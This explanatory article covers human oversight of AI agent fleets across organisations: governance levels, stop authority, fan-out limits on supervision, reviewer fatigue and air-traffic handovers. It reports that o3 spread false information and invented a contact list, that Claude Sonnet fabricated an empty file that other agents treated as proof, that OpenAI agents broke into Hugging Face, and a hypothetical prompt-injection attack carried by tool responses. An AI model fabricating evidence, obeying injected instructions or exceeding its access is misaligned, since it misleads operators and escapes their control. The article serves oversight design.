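# Human control of AI agent fleets that span organisations, countries and infrastructures

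## Agents, operators and who can give orders

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it plan a step, use tools such as a browser or a payment system, observe the result and repeat. Organisations increasingly run agents in groups. An operator is the person or team that runs the agents and can give them orders, and a fleet is a set of agents working at the same time for one or more operators. Human control of a fleet means people can find out what the agents are doing, change it, hand supervision to someone else, stop the work and fix what went wrong.

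Controlling one agent inside one company is mostly an engineering problem. It also becomes a question of who has authority once agents start other agents, hold credentials (keys or tokens that prove permission to use a system) at several companies, and act on computers in several countries. Aviation, finance and electricity supply have faced a similar problem for decades, because their fast automated equipment belongs to many owners and somebody has to be able to halt it.

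### A purchasing agent and its sub-agents

An imaginary French company buys electronic parts. Its purchasing manager gives an agent a budget and a shopping list. The agent starts two more agents, one to negotiate with a supplier in Vietnam and one with a supplier in Mexico. The first agent is an orchestrator, an agent or program that gives tasks to other agents, and the two negotiators are its sub-agents. The orchestrator delegates when it passes on a task together with part of its permissions. All three agents run on machines that the company rents from a cloud host and depend on a language model from an outside provider. The negotiations take place on an online marketplace. The company is the principal throughout, because the agents act on its authority and it answers for what they do.

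*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, breaks an agent down further. The model does the planning. A "harness" turns the model's output into actions, feeds the outcomes back, and can hold checkpoints where a person must approve the next step. A "scaffold" adds tools, memory and access to services. The division matters for control because people can intervene at each part, and different companies may own different parts. One specification can also run as many separate instances, each with its own working context, so an order to "stop the purchasing agent" could mean the instance negotiating with Mexico or every copy the company has running.

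The French company in the purchasing example is a short step beyond current practice, so it is not a typical deployment. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that in mid-2026 few organisations connected their agents to one another by design. Coding tools were the main exception, since they already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. But the commercial pieces of the purchasing example do exist. Pactum supplies agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, although so far people negotiate on the suppliers' side. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases.

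### Who can act on the fleet

At least seven parties can affect these three agents. The table assumes ordinary commercial arrangements, which a contract could widen or narrow.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | What lies beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (the purchasing manager) | The orchestrator's reports and requests for approval | The task, by cancelling it or refusing approval | Sub-agents that the reports leave out |
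| Deploying company | Logs and permissions of its own agents | Its agents, and the credentials it issued | The suppliers' systems, and orders already placed |
| Model provider | Requests to its model and the replies | The company's access to the model | Effects that no agent reports back; agents that switch to another model |
| Cloud host | Machines, network traffic and usage | The machines it rents out | The business meaning of the traffic; agents running elsewhere |
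| Platform (the marketplace) | Offers, messages and orders on its own site | Accounts and pending orders on that site | Dealings by email or on other sites |
| Counterparty (a supplier) | The messages and orders it receives | Its own side of the deal | The buyer's internal limits and approvals |
| Regulator | Documents and incident reports that firms must file, and whatever it finds by investigating | Nothing directly; it can order firms to act | Firms outside its jurisdiction |

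None of the parties in the table can control the whole fleet. The deploying company comes closest, but its control does not extend to the supplier. The platform has some control, within narrow limits. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a digital environment, the organisers banned OpenAI's o3 after it had spread false information for months. Reid and colleagues consider the ban a genuine remedy, but point out that it came after the damage and covered only the organisers' own platform.

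The European Union's AI Act names some of these parties, dividing duties between the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer who uses the system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that model providers have more technical expertise and resources, but system providers and deployers know which tools an agent has and where it works. A model provider cannot fully foresee risks that arise only after someone else has connected its model to a payment system.

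What the authorities learn after an accident is split in the same way. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* explains that model providers report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. It adds that when several providers' systems cause harm together, each provider reports only what its own logs show. Pooling the logs would be of limited help. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which state-of-the-art AI identified the agent responsible for a failed task in 53.5% of cases, and the decisive step in 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to annotate the failure logs, and marked 15 to 30% of cases as uncertain. Those investigators had full access to the logs, whereas the French company and its Mexican supplier would each start with half.

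### Five parts of control

"Control" covers several abilities, and a person can have some without the others. It helps to distinguish seeing, directing, handing over, stopping, and undoing or restarting.

Seeing a fleet means knowing which agents are running, for whom, and what they have done. Even inside one company, the record of a decision may be scattered across the contexts of several agents, so a reviewer can read every log and still not understand the decision as a whole. A fleet can also produce more activity than any reviewer can follow.

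Directing means giving an instruction that takes effect. A person can see everything agents do and still fail to direct them, as happened in another episode from the AI Village. In mid-2025, o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a plausible name, and from then on the other agents treated the file as proof that the list was real. According to Reid and colleagues, four agents searched for the list over four days, spending more than eight hours each. The humans had full visibility and could message every agent, and they repeatedly said that the list did not exist, but the search ended only when a human halted it.

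Handing over means transferring control and responsibility to another operator. Suppose the purchasing manager goes home and a colleague in Mexico City takes the night shift. The colleague needs the right credentials, a list of open offers, and a clear account of the promises that already bind the company. The agents' settings also have to change so that the agents follow the colleague's orders instead of the manager's. Otherwise, both people will be in command of the fleet.

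Stopping means halting the agents or cutting off their access. Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers have the authority to pause a workflow, cancel an agent's access to its tools and force a return to manual operation. They warn that otherwise people "can approve but cannot meaningfully intervene". Stopping the orchestrator does not by itself stop the two negotiators, which may carry on unsupervised.

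Undoing means returning to an earlier good state, and restarting means resuming work once the fault is gone. A company can save checkpoints of its own systems and go back to one. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, and that for consequential, irreversible actions there may be none. The French company can restore its order database, but that does not undo the shipment of the parts.

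These abilities can also work against each other. For example, the orchestrator might reserve stock with both suppliers, intending to keep the cheaper offer and release the other. If the manager halts the fleet before the release, the company has two reservations and no running agent to cancel either. An immediate halt is worth that expense if the agents are doing harm, but not if they are merely slow.

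### The right to order a stop and the ability to carry it out

The AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Deployers must monitor the system and suspend its use when it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the first rule assumes the conditions that are hardest to meet with agents, namely that an overseer can follow their behaviour in real time and that their actions can technically be halted or reversed. They also find that, although providers must design oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to put complex measures into practice.

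The purchasing manager's stop button may have even less legal backing. The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and buying electronic parts is not an obvious high-risk use. The classification could depend heavily on the vendor's documents. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, from instructions to contracts. If the system is not high-risk, the manager's power to stop the agents would depend mainly on the company's contracts and its own engineering.

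Unlike an engineer, a regulator has a strong right to order agents stopped but no technical means of stopping them. Gardhouse and colleagues quote the legal scholar Michiel Luchtman, who notes that the Commission can sanction a firm that refuses to cooperate but needs the help of national authorities for physical coercion. An order to stop therefore passes from an official to a company's lawyers and then to an engineer with the right password, any of whom may be asleep or in another country.

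A cloud host can switch off rented machines quickly, but it may lack the right to do so. It needs grounds in its contract or in law, and it may interrupt much innocent work along with the harmful kind. Reid and colleagues note that it is also unclear what legal cover an operator would have for the interruption caused by triggering a halt across infrastructure that many organisations share. Legal protection could matter as much as engineering, because an operator who fears a lawsuit may wait for instructions.

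One remedy would be a coordinating authority, a recognised right to give orders that bind several operators. In the purchasing example, nobody has this authority over the company, both suppliers, the marketplace and the cloud host together.

### Three levels of governance

How far a stop order reaches depends on what rules the parties share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three levels by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. An organisation changes level by choosing where to deploy, and greater agent capability does not by itself change the level.

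Under single governance, which the report calls "singular", one organisation governs every agent. The orchestrator and its two sub-agents are an example. The company sets their permissions, keeps their logs and can shut all of them down without asking anyone. It may rely on a vendor for some of this, but Reid and colleagues treat a company and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent, so the vendor's involvement does not change the level of governance.

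Federated governance begins when several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. The purchasing example is federated if the suppliers also use agents and all sides have accepted the marketplace's terms. An agreement sets out obligations, liability and how disputes are handled, while shared infrastructure provides, for example, common message formats, identity checks and monitoring. The Australian government's summary, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), compares this with a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and it is routine because they work under a shared framework.

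In open governance, a company cannot assume that other parties follow the same rules. Suppose the sub-agent dealing with Mexico finds a cheaper seller in a public directory, outside the marketplace. The company may not know who is behind that seller, or whether it is dealing with a person or a machine. Reid and colleagues see two options. The company can restrict its agent to a narrow task with few tools, or let it deal only with others that follow the same voluntary standards. The second option needs infrastructure that barely exists. The technical standards for digital identity are mature, but no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents. Cancelling a credential before it expires (revocation) is also difficult, because no central party stays in contact with everyone who might check it.

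An organisation has less control at each successive level because its controls depend on ownership. A company can read a log, change a permission or switch off a machine because it owns them. At the federated level, it must rely on an agreement for anything the other party owns, and such agreements work only as fast as their procedures allow. At the open level, it can do little more than restrain its own agents and refuse to deal with others. In the example, all three levels occur in a single afternoon. The orchestrator talks to its sub-agents at the first level, one sub-agent bargains on the marketplace at the second, and the other strays into the third.

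A company can also change level without noticing. A system built for human suppliers becomes a network of independently governed agents when a supplier starts using an agent to handle its side of the exchange. The buyer's own software has not changed, but its tests no longer reflect the system it is part of.

### The outdated spending limit

Two conditions make the loss of reach serious: cross-organisational opacity and cross-boundary irreversibility. Reid and colleagues define opacity as neither organisation being able to inspect the other's agents or monitoring. Each organisation keeps its own logs, identity records and monitoring, and these stay separate unless someone builds a way to combine them. Irreversibility means that once an agent has made a commitment or transferred data across the boundary, its organisation cannot reverse this alone. It has to rely on cooperation, a contractual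 dispute procedure or the law, all of which move only as fast as people or legal processes allow.

In their hypothetical example, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace, but the limit is a typing error and should have been $10,000. The agent negotiates with a seller's agent for a few days. Partway through, the person responsible notices the error and corrects the limit in the company's access-management system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The seller can now ship goods or allocate stock, and the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

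Nobody in this story was careless about oversight in the usual sense. The human noticed the mistake in time, had the right to correct it, and used the proper system. But the human couldn't direct the agent because the correction never reached it, and couldn't undo the deal because the deal had crossed a boundary. The seller made things worse by not questioning the offer, which it had no reason to do because it couldn't see the buyer's access system.

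Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent could seek confirmation before it commits to the final deal, and that the marketplace could impose a cooling-off period before transactions clear. The buyer can add the confirmation step alone, but a cooling-off period requires the marketplace to act and delays every deal, including the great majority in which nothing is wrong. For a $10,000 mistake, the confirmation step is probably enough. A cooling-off period is worth the delay when a company cannot rely on its own check, for instance because a thousand instances of its agent are running on the same flawed specification.

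### When harm outruns the people entitled to stop it

Catastrophic risk differs from a bad hardware deal in how fast the harm spreads and how many organisations it reaches. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which the attacker hides instructions in the responses of a software tool that many organisations' agents use. Some agents carry out the instructions, others pass them along in summaries, and within hours the same instructions are running at dozens of organisations that have no business relationship. An organisation that notices can stop its own agents but not anyone else's, and at first none has a list of the others affected, so harm can spread faster than the people entitled to stop it can find one another.

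Reid and colleagues say that no standards body has brought operators together to arrange halts across platforms, rollbacks across software registries and joint incident response. The evidence that this gap will prove catastrophic is still thin, because much of the case rests on constructed scenarios and on agent ecosystems that do not yet exist at scale. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources says that none of the failures is entirely new, and that agents change the speed, the scale and the number of chances for a person to intervene. That is a fair correction to the more dramatic accounts, but it is only partly reassuring, because existing emergency arrangements depend on people having time to telephone each other. Part of the concern is also no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

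The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo based on a 2026 workshop in Paris, calls for standard identifiers for agents and for automated containment that works at the speed of AI systems. Automation could remove the need for a telephone call, but people would still have to agree beforehand on who may set the conditions that trigger containment, whose agents it may halt, and who pays if it is triggered by mistake.

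## How many machines one person can supervise

Every kind of control over a fleet takes somebody's attention, whether to read a report, answer an agent's question or order a stop. For more than twenty years, robotics researchers have estimated how many machines one person can supervise, a number they call fan-out. They developed the estimate for small ground robots, but it also applies to AI agents with some adjustments.

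### The fan-out estimate

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it keeps working acceptably without attention. After that, a person needs some interaction time to bring the robot back up to standard.

Suppose that an agent runs for 20 minutes unattended and then needs 4 minutes of attention. During those 20 minutes its operator can attend to five other agents for 4 minutes each, and is free again just as the first one needs help. Including the first agent, the operator can supervise six:

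fan-out = unattended running time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6

Each agent takes 4 minutes out of every 24, or one sixth of the operator's time, so six agents take all of it. The estimate is an upper limit because it leaves no time for breaks, notes or a phone call from a supplier.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses the same idea to work out how a robot's autonomy and interface together free up a person's time. In the example, either doubling the agent's unattended running time or halving the attention it needs would raise the estimate from six agents to 11.

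The formula assumes that the operator is free whenever a machine needs help. Mary Cummings, who studies how people supervise drones, added a term for waiting time in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed the problem. If each agent waits 4 minutes on average, the estimate falls sharply:

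fan-out = unattended running time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 20 ÷ (4 + 4) + 1 = 3.5

In practice that means three agents. Waiting time is hard to plan with because it depends on the number of agents, which is what the formula is supposed to calculate. Adding agents lengthens the queue, so a team has to measure the wait with as many agents as it intends to run.

Measured values for independent robots tend to be modest. Olsen and Wood use a closely related equation in *Fan-out*. In their simulated search task, the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). The plateau depends heavily on the task, and some tasks seem to have none. In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that could not. By the simple formula, a planning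 robot would need about 43% of a person's time and a non-planning robot about 60%.

An AI agent's neglect time ends when its work drops below an acceptable standard. The gap between requests for help in a log can overstate this time, because an agent may keep running after that point. The AI Village agents that searched for a non-existent contact list ran for hours without human help, but their useful unattended time was close to zero.

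Interaction time also grows with the amount of work to check. Suppose an improved coding agent runs for 40 minutes instead of 20 but produces twice as much code, which takes 8 minutes to review instead of 4. The fan-out is still six. Longer runs let a person supervise more agents only if checking time grows more slowly than output.

### One commander and a hundred vehicles

Evidence for a much higher number comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. It examines the programme's final exercise, held in November 2021 at a mock town in Fort Campbell, where drones and ground rovers searched buildings, located targets and dealt with simulated threats. Two commanders took turns, and the researchers collected data over twelve shifts.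 Because of rain, four of those shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and had no direct view of the vehicles. In engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024), Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback who selects a "play" and makes small adjustments. The team prepared a mission plan beforehand, and the commander released it in phases or ordered extra "tactics", such as surveying a building. Dispatcher software could choose suitable vehicles nearby. Nobody steered the vehicles individually; they planned their own routes, and charged drones could replace those with low batteries.

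To measure workload, the researchers fitted the commander with a chest strap and a microphone, and put a noise meter on the table. Every five seconds, neural networks estimated workload on a scale from 0 to 100, using heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue.

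The commanders were overloaded in 377 of 12,181 usable sensor-based estimates, or 3.1%, and never underloaded. The estimates averaged about 47, while the commanders' own workload ratings averaged 33. Operators who feel fine may therefore be closer to their limit than they think, although stress probably inflated the sensor readings. Self-reports can also be missing when they are most needed. The researchers missed a planned set of ratings during one spell of overload because of the distraction.

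Overload depended less on the number of vehicles than on what the commander had to do with them. The longest unbroken spell of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, when the commander was trying to get orders through to about 30 simulated vehicles on a shift when the mobile network kept failing. Half an hour later, with the system running again, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles at work, and the workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range.

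The busiest shift was on visitors' day, when the team wanted to get 91 real vehicles moving at once. During the first 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates showed overload, compared with about 5% afterwards. Many vehicles blocked one another at launch. The commander would normally have waited for them to get clear on their own, but with an audience watching, began issuing orders early. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) explains that DARPA had deliberately restricted the launch area and deployment time to make teams deal with this problem. The fan-out formula doesn't account for it, because it treats machines as independent.

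Both commanders said that choosing vehicles one by one added to their workload. One felt "red lined" when unable to trust the automatic allocation, for example when it mixed real and simulated drones. The commander then had to pick out only the simulated ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew near the launch area. On another occasion, the display showed vehicle positions that were at least half a minute out of date, and the commander kept giving orders while "flying blind".

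The "100" in the title needs some qualification, because when one commander had more than 100 working vehicles, the total included simulated ones, which never crash into each other or block a launch. The team planned to fly 118 real vehicles on one single-commander shift, but network trouble grounded nearly all of them and the team restarted with 81. The shift with 140 real vehicles in the launch area had two commanders, who split the town between them. One found the work easier than usual, but the other found it harder because they had to keep a colleague informed, so adding a second supervisor does not simply double capacity.

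The study has other limits. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of one person supervising one large drone. The noise meter malfunctioned on every shift, and speech data were missing on several. Other people changed batteries, watched for danger and ran the dispatcher, so the person commanding the swarm did not run it alone. Most importantly, Adams and colleagues measured how hard the commanders worked, but not how many faults they missed.

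A second OFFSET team aimed even higher, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) raises the question of whether one operator can command more than 150 vehicles. In The Engineer's *100 strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams, with delivery drones in mind, calls her team's work a first step and not "a final solution".

The OFFSET number is so much larger than 2.30 or eight because the commander gave orders to groups. On visitors' day, one order was meant for almost 60 vehicles. If such an order takes a minute to prepare, the commander spends about a second on each vehicle. An orchestrator could do the same for a fleet of software agents by turning one instruction into tasks for dozens of sub-agents. But this saves no time when a person has to deal with the sub-agents individually, which is likely when something has gone wrong. A fleet's fan-out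 is therefore much smaller during trouble than during normal work, and staffing should be based on the smaller number.

### What usage data show about coding agents

Coding agents provide the largest body of evidence on how people supervise software. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) describes how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before many actions, but users can approve everything automatically. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with experience of around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

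Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the work that follows one instruction. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible and resembles what the OFFSET commanders did. However, people who stay with a product for 750 sessions may differ from those who give up, and they probably give the agent harder tasks.

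Anthropic said in March 2026 that users approve 93% of the permission requests they see. The approval rate alone is a poor measure of the quality of oversight. Suppose a user approves 93% of 1,000 requests, 20 of which are dangerous. The 70 refused requests could include all 20 dangerous ones and only 50 harmless ones, or they could all be harmless, which would mean the user approved every dangerous request.

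Interruptions are also hard to interpret, because a user may interrupt an agent to stop it from deleting a database or just to change the colour of a button. Usage logs record what people did, but not how many harmful actions they saw and failed to recognise, which is the most important number. The logs also cannot show whether someone read a request before approving it, though an approval within half a second strongly suggests that they did not.

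A controlled experiment could supply the missing figure for how many agents one person can supervise. Researchers would randomly assign people to supervise one, two, four or eight coding agents, plant known faults in the agents' work, and count how many each person caught. They would also need to measure the quality of the finished work. Eight agents could produce more code than two but leave more faults in it, and a study that counted only completed tasks would make the larger fleet look better.

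Results from programming may also be too optimistic for other work. Reid and colleagues describe software engineering as something of an exception, because programs can check much of the output and errors show up quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to verify the result. In long-term planning, there may be no correct answer to compare a plan with, and early mistakes compound. An agent that drafts contracts may therefore need far more of a person's time than one that writes code, even if both run for equally long.

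### When every machine asks at once

Average workload is a poor guide to how many machines one person can supervise if one event can make many of them need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars held up traffic while they waited. The company suspended its service, and later said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

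Waymo's confirmation step was a reasonable precaution when one set of traffic lights failed, because a person could look at the scene within seconds and the delay was trivial. It became a hazard when thousands of lights failed, because the safe response to uncertainty was to wait, and waiting cars blocked the road.

Suppose 600 vehicles each need 2 minutes of help an hour. That adds up to 1,200 minutes of work an hour, which occupies 20 staff, so each person covers 30 vehicles. If all 600 vehicles ask for help at the same moment, each worker has 30 requests to answer, and the last vehicle gets its answer after an hour. The average vehicle waits almost half an hour before anyone looks at it.

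Even on a normal day, 20 staff would be too few, since they would have no spare time and a queue would form whenever requests happened to bunch together. Five more people would solve that problem, but clearing the surge would still take 48 minutes. Clearing it in 5 minutes would take 240 staff, most of whom would usually have nothing to do.

Reducing the number of questions is usually cheaper. A supervisor could make a single decision for a whole district, such as "treat every dark signal as a four-way stop". This is group command again, and it brings a different risk, since a wrong answer would affect hundreds of cars instead of one. A company could limit that risk by applying the decision to a few cars first, if the emergency allows time. Stock exchanges deal with some surges by pausing trading automatically, but a pause is only safe where stopping does little harm.

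Remote help can also cross borders. In February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer told a US Senate hearing that some of the workers who assist its cars are in the Philippines. The company says they advise the cars but do not drive them. It later said that about 70 assistants were on duty at any one time for around 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Staff in another country are unlikely to lose power at the same time as San Francisco, but they depend on a long communications link, and local police who need a car moved cannot speak to them in person.

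A stoppage in China seems to have had a different cause. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, some with passengers inside. Police preliminarily attributed the stoppage to a system malfunction. It remains unclear from that explanation whether requests for help also overwhelmed Baidu's remote staff, so it would be wrong to count Wuhan as a second case of the San Francisco problem. If a central system fails, extra remote staff may not help much, because they may depend on the same system to reach the cars.

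Many agents in a fleet could need help at once, or their operators could lose contact with them. If a supplier changed the format of its invoices, a thousand purchasing agents might ask their operators what to do within the same minute. If a shared login service went down, the agents might be stuck and the operators unable to reach them. Before deciding how many agents one person can supervise, an operator should know what the agents will do while they wait. A purchasing agent that pauses before placing an order usually does little harm, but one that pauses after reserving stock at two suppliers can keep other buyers from getting that stock.

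### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers who have enough time for each request can still review it poorly because of automation bias and approval fatigue. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. Approval fatigue is a decline in attention as a person approves one request after another. The two reinforce each other. After seeing 300 good recommendations in a row, a reviewer is tired and also has a sensible reason to trust the next one.

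*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that overseers fail to detect inaccurate outputs, fail to intervene effectively, and sometimes add errors of their own. It argues that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to act on it. If either is missing, an organisation can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so. An approval button that someone has to press every minute is a good example of this illusion.

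Time also limits how many requests one person can review. If a proper check takes 5 minutes, one person can make at most 96 in an eight-hour shift. If 400 requests arrive in that shift, the reviewer has 72 seconds for each. The reviewer can check 96 properly and leave 304 waiting, or approve all 400 after a glance, which most managers would be slower to notice than a backlog.

### Four ways to make review work

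A company could set a quota, for instance no more than 10 requests per reviewer per hour, and make extra requests wait or send them to someone else. This protects the time for each check only if managers accept that agents will sometimes sit idle. Otherwise the agents, or the people who configure them, have a reason to bundle several actions into one request, which again leaves the reviewer less time to check each action. A quota also doesn't reduce automation bias, since a reviewer can spend 5 minutes on a request and still believe everything in it.

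Sorting requests by risk makes better use of the same reviewer. If only 40 of the 400 requests involve payments, deletions or other actions that are hard to reverse, a reviewer can check them in 3 hours and 20 minutes. However, any dangerous request that the sorting misses never reaches a person. Actions that look harmless individually can also cause harm together, as when one agent reads a customer list and another sends an email. The sorting should therefore depend on what an action can do rather than on the agent's description of it.

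The reviewer can use some of the remaining time to check a random sample of the requests sorted as low-risk. If 1% of those 360 requests are dangerous, a sample of 20 a day has only about an 18% chance of including one, but the chance rises to about 98% over 20 working days. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that the sorting is faulty, though it is unlikely to stop any particular accident. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over many tasks and leads to changes in the system.

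A company can test a reviewer by seeding the work with known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports do something similar when X-ray software adds images of weapons to the scans of ordinary bags. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. Approval rates don't provide this information, which a company can use to compare a reviewer who supervises four agents with one who supervises eight.

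The test's value depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. Obvious typing mistakes would overstate the reviewer's ability, and the reviewer may learn to recognise the company's fakes without improving at finding real faults. Real faults may also be subtler than the planted ones, so a company should treat the 80% figure as optimistic. Engineers must also ensure that a fake payment is never sent if the reviewer approves it. Even so, it is hard to see how an organisation could justify claiming effective oversight without some test of this kind.

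AI-assisted review offers the largest gain in capacity. A second model reads every request first, and passes the suspicious ones to a person or highlights the parts that need attention. Suppose the model misses 10% of dangerous requests and the person misses 20%. If both check every request and their mistakes are unrelated, 2% of dangerous requests get past both. But if the person approves whatever the model has cleared, the miss rate is 10%, the same as with the model alone. A reviewing model may also share blind spots with the agents, particularly if both run on the same underlying model.

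A company can find out which of these situations it is in by planting faults that the reviewing model is known to miss and checking whether the person still finds them. If the catch rate falls as the company adds agents, each person is supervising too many, even if the fan-out formula allows more.

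## Handing control from one operator to another

When a shift ends, or one person has more agents than they can supervise, another operator has to take over. Air traffic controllers hand over control many times an hour. Each controller manages a block of airspace called a sector, and a long flight may cross dozens of sectors in several countries.

### How controllers pass on an aircraft

Suppose an aircraft will cross from one sector into the next at 14:00. At about 13:55 the first controller offers it to the second. If they do this by voice, the first controller gives the aircraft's position, then its identity and assigned altitude, according to *Radar Handoff*, a US Army training text.

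The second controller looks for the aircraft on the radar screen and accepts it by saying "radar contact". Integrated Publishing's *Transfer Of Radar Identification* also lists "unable" as a permitted reply. Under *Regulatory Article 3233*, British military controllers also read the information back, so the first controller has a chance to notice a misheard number.

At about 13:58 the first controller tells the pilots to switch to the second controller's radio frequency. This transfer of communication usually happens one or two minutes before the aircraft reaches the boundary, according to *ATC Unit Coordination* in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary. For those two minutes the second controller can talk to the pilots but should not change their route or altitude unless the two controllers have agreed on an early release. Responsibility normally passes at 14:00, when the aircraft crosses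 the boundary.

*Transfer of Control*, also from SKYbrary, gives the principle behind this sequence: only one unit controls a flight at any time. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, a unit cannot hand over responsibility without the receiving unit's consent. The first controller therefore stays responsible at least until the second accepts, and in this example for about four minutes after that.

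If the second controller replies "unable" or does not reply, the first has to keep the aircraft out of the next sector, for example by turning it or making it circle. This is inconvenient, but the controller who knows most about the flight remains responsible for it and has a good reason to offer the handover early. *Section 4. Transfer of Radar Identification*, in the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules for controllers, allows exceptions where a radar handover is not feasible, if both sides agree on them beforehand.

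### The lever at Nogales

In the early hours of 25 April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection was flying a Predator B, a large drone, along the Mexican border in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes two handovers that night. At 03:00 one pilot took over from another after a briefing he called normal. About half an hour later his console froze, and he decided to move control to the console beside it, which a Border Patrol agent had been using to operate the camera.

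The two consoles had levers that looked identical, but one lever's function depended on which console was flying the drone. Its middle position locked the camera's iris on the camera console but cut off the engine's fuel on the flying console. When the pilot switched consoles, the lever was still in the middle position from controlling the camera, so it cut off the engine's fuel.

The checklist should have prevented this, because it required pilots in both seats, matching lever positions, and readiness to switch back. The agency's procedure called for the avionics technician to act as the second pilot, but this did not happen. The pilot later said he had been in a hurry and had neither used the checklist nor matched the levers.

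An engine warning appeared four seconds after the switch. The control station used the same sound for every warning, and the technician thought this one was about a lost satellite connection. The pilot could see the drone was losing height but did not know why. He and the technician decided to shut off the ground transmitter to trigger the drone's lost-link procedure. The drone was supposed to climb to a safe altitude and fly a preset route until someone restored contact, but it could not climb without an engine.

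An instructor arrived soon afterwards and saw that the levers were in the wrong position. By then the drone had sunk too low for the radio link, so nobody could send the correction. There was a backup satellite link, but the drone had turned it off to save its battery, and the automatic ignition system could not work without that link. The drone hit the ground in a sparsely populated area about 17 minutes after the switch, and nobody was hurt.

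The NTSB found that the probable causes were the skipped checklist and the absence of an instructor, who should have been in the control station whenever this pilot flew. It also blamed repeated console failures that nobody had resolved, poor maintenance by the manufacturer and weak supervision by the agency. The log listed 16 earlier lockups in less than five months. The pilot had 519 hours on an older Predator, whose console lacked this lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. He had not completed the ground or flight training modules on handovers.

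A checklist is a weak safeguard here because people need it when a console has just failed and they feel rushed. A lock that kept a console from taking control until its levers matched those on the other console would not rely on anyone's memory. The lock could also block an urgent transfer, so it would need an override, but the pilot would at least see the mismatch before using the override.

The accident pilot had also inherited the lost-link procedure. A different pilot had set its initial altitude to 9,000 feet during preparation, but air traffic controllers expected the drone to fly at 15,000 feet. The accident pilot did not tell them which route and altitude to expect, although the flight permit required it. An incoming operator therefore needs to know both what a machine is doing now and what it will do if contact fails.

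### Two opposite orders over Überlingen

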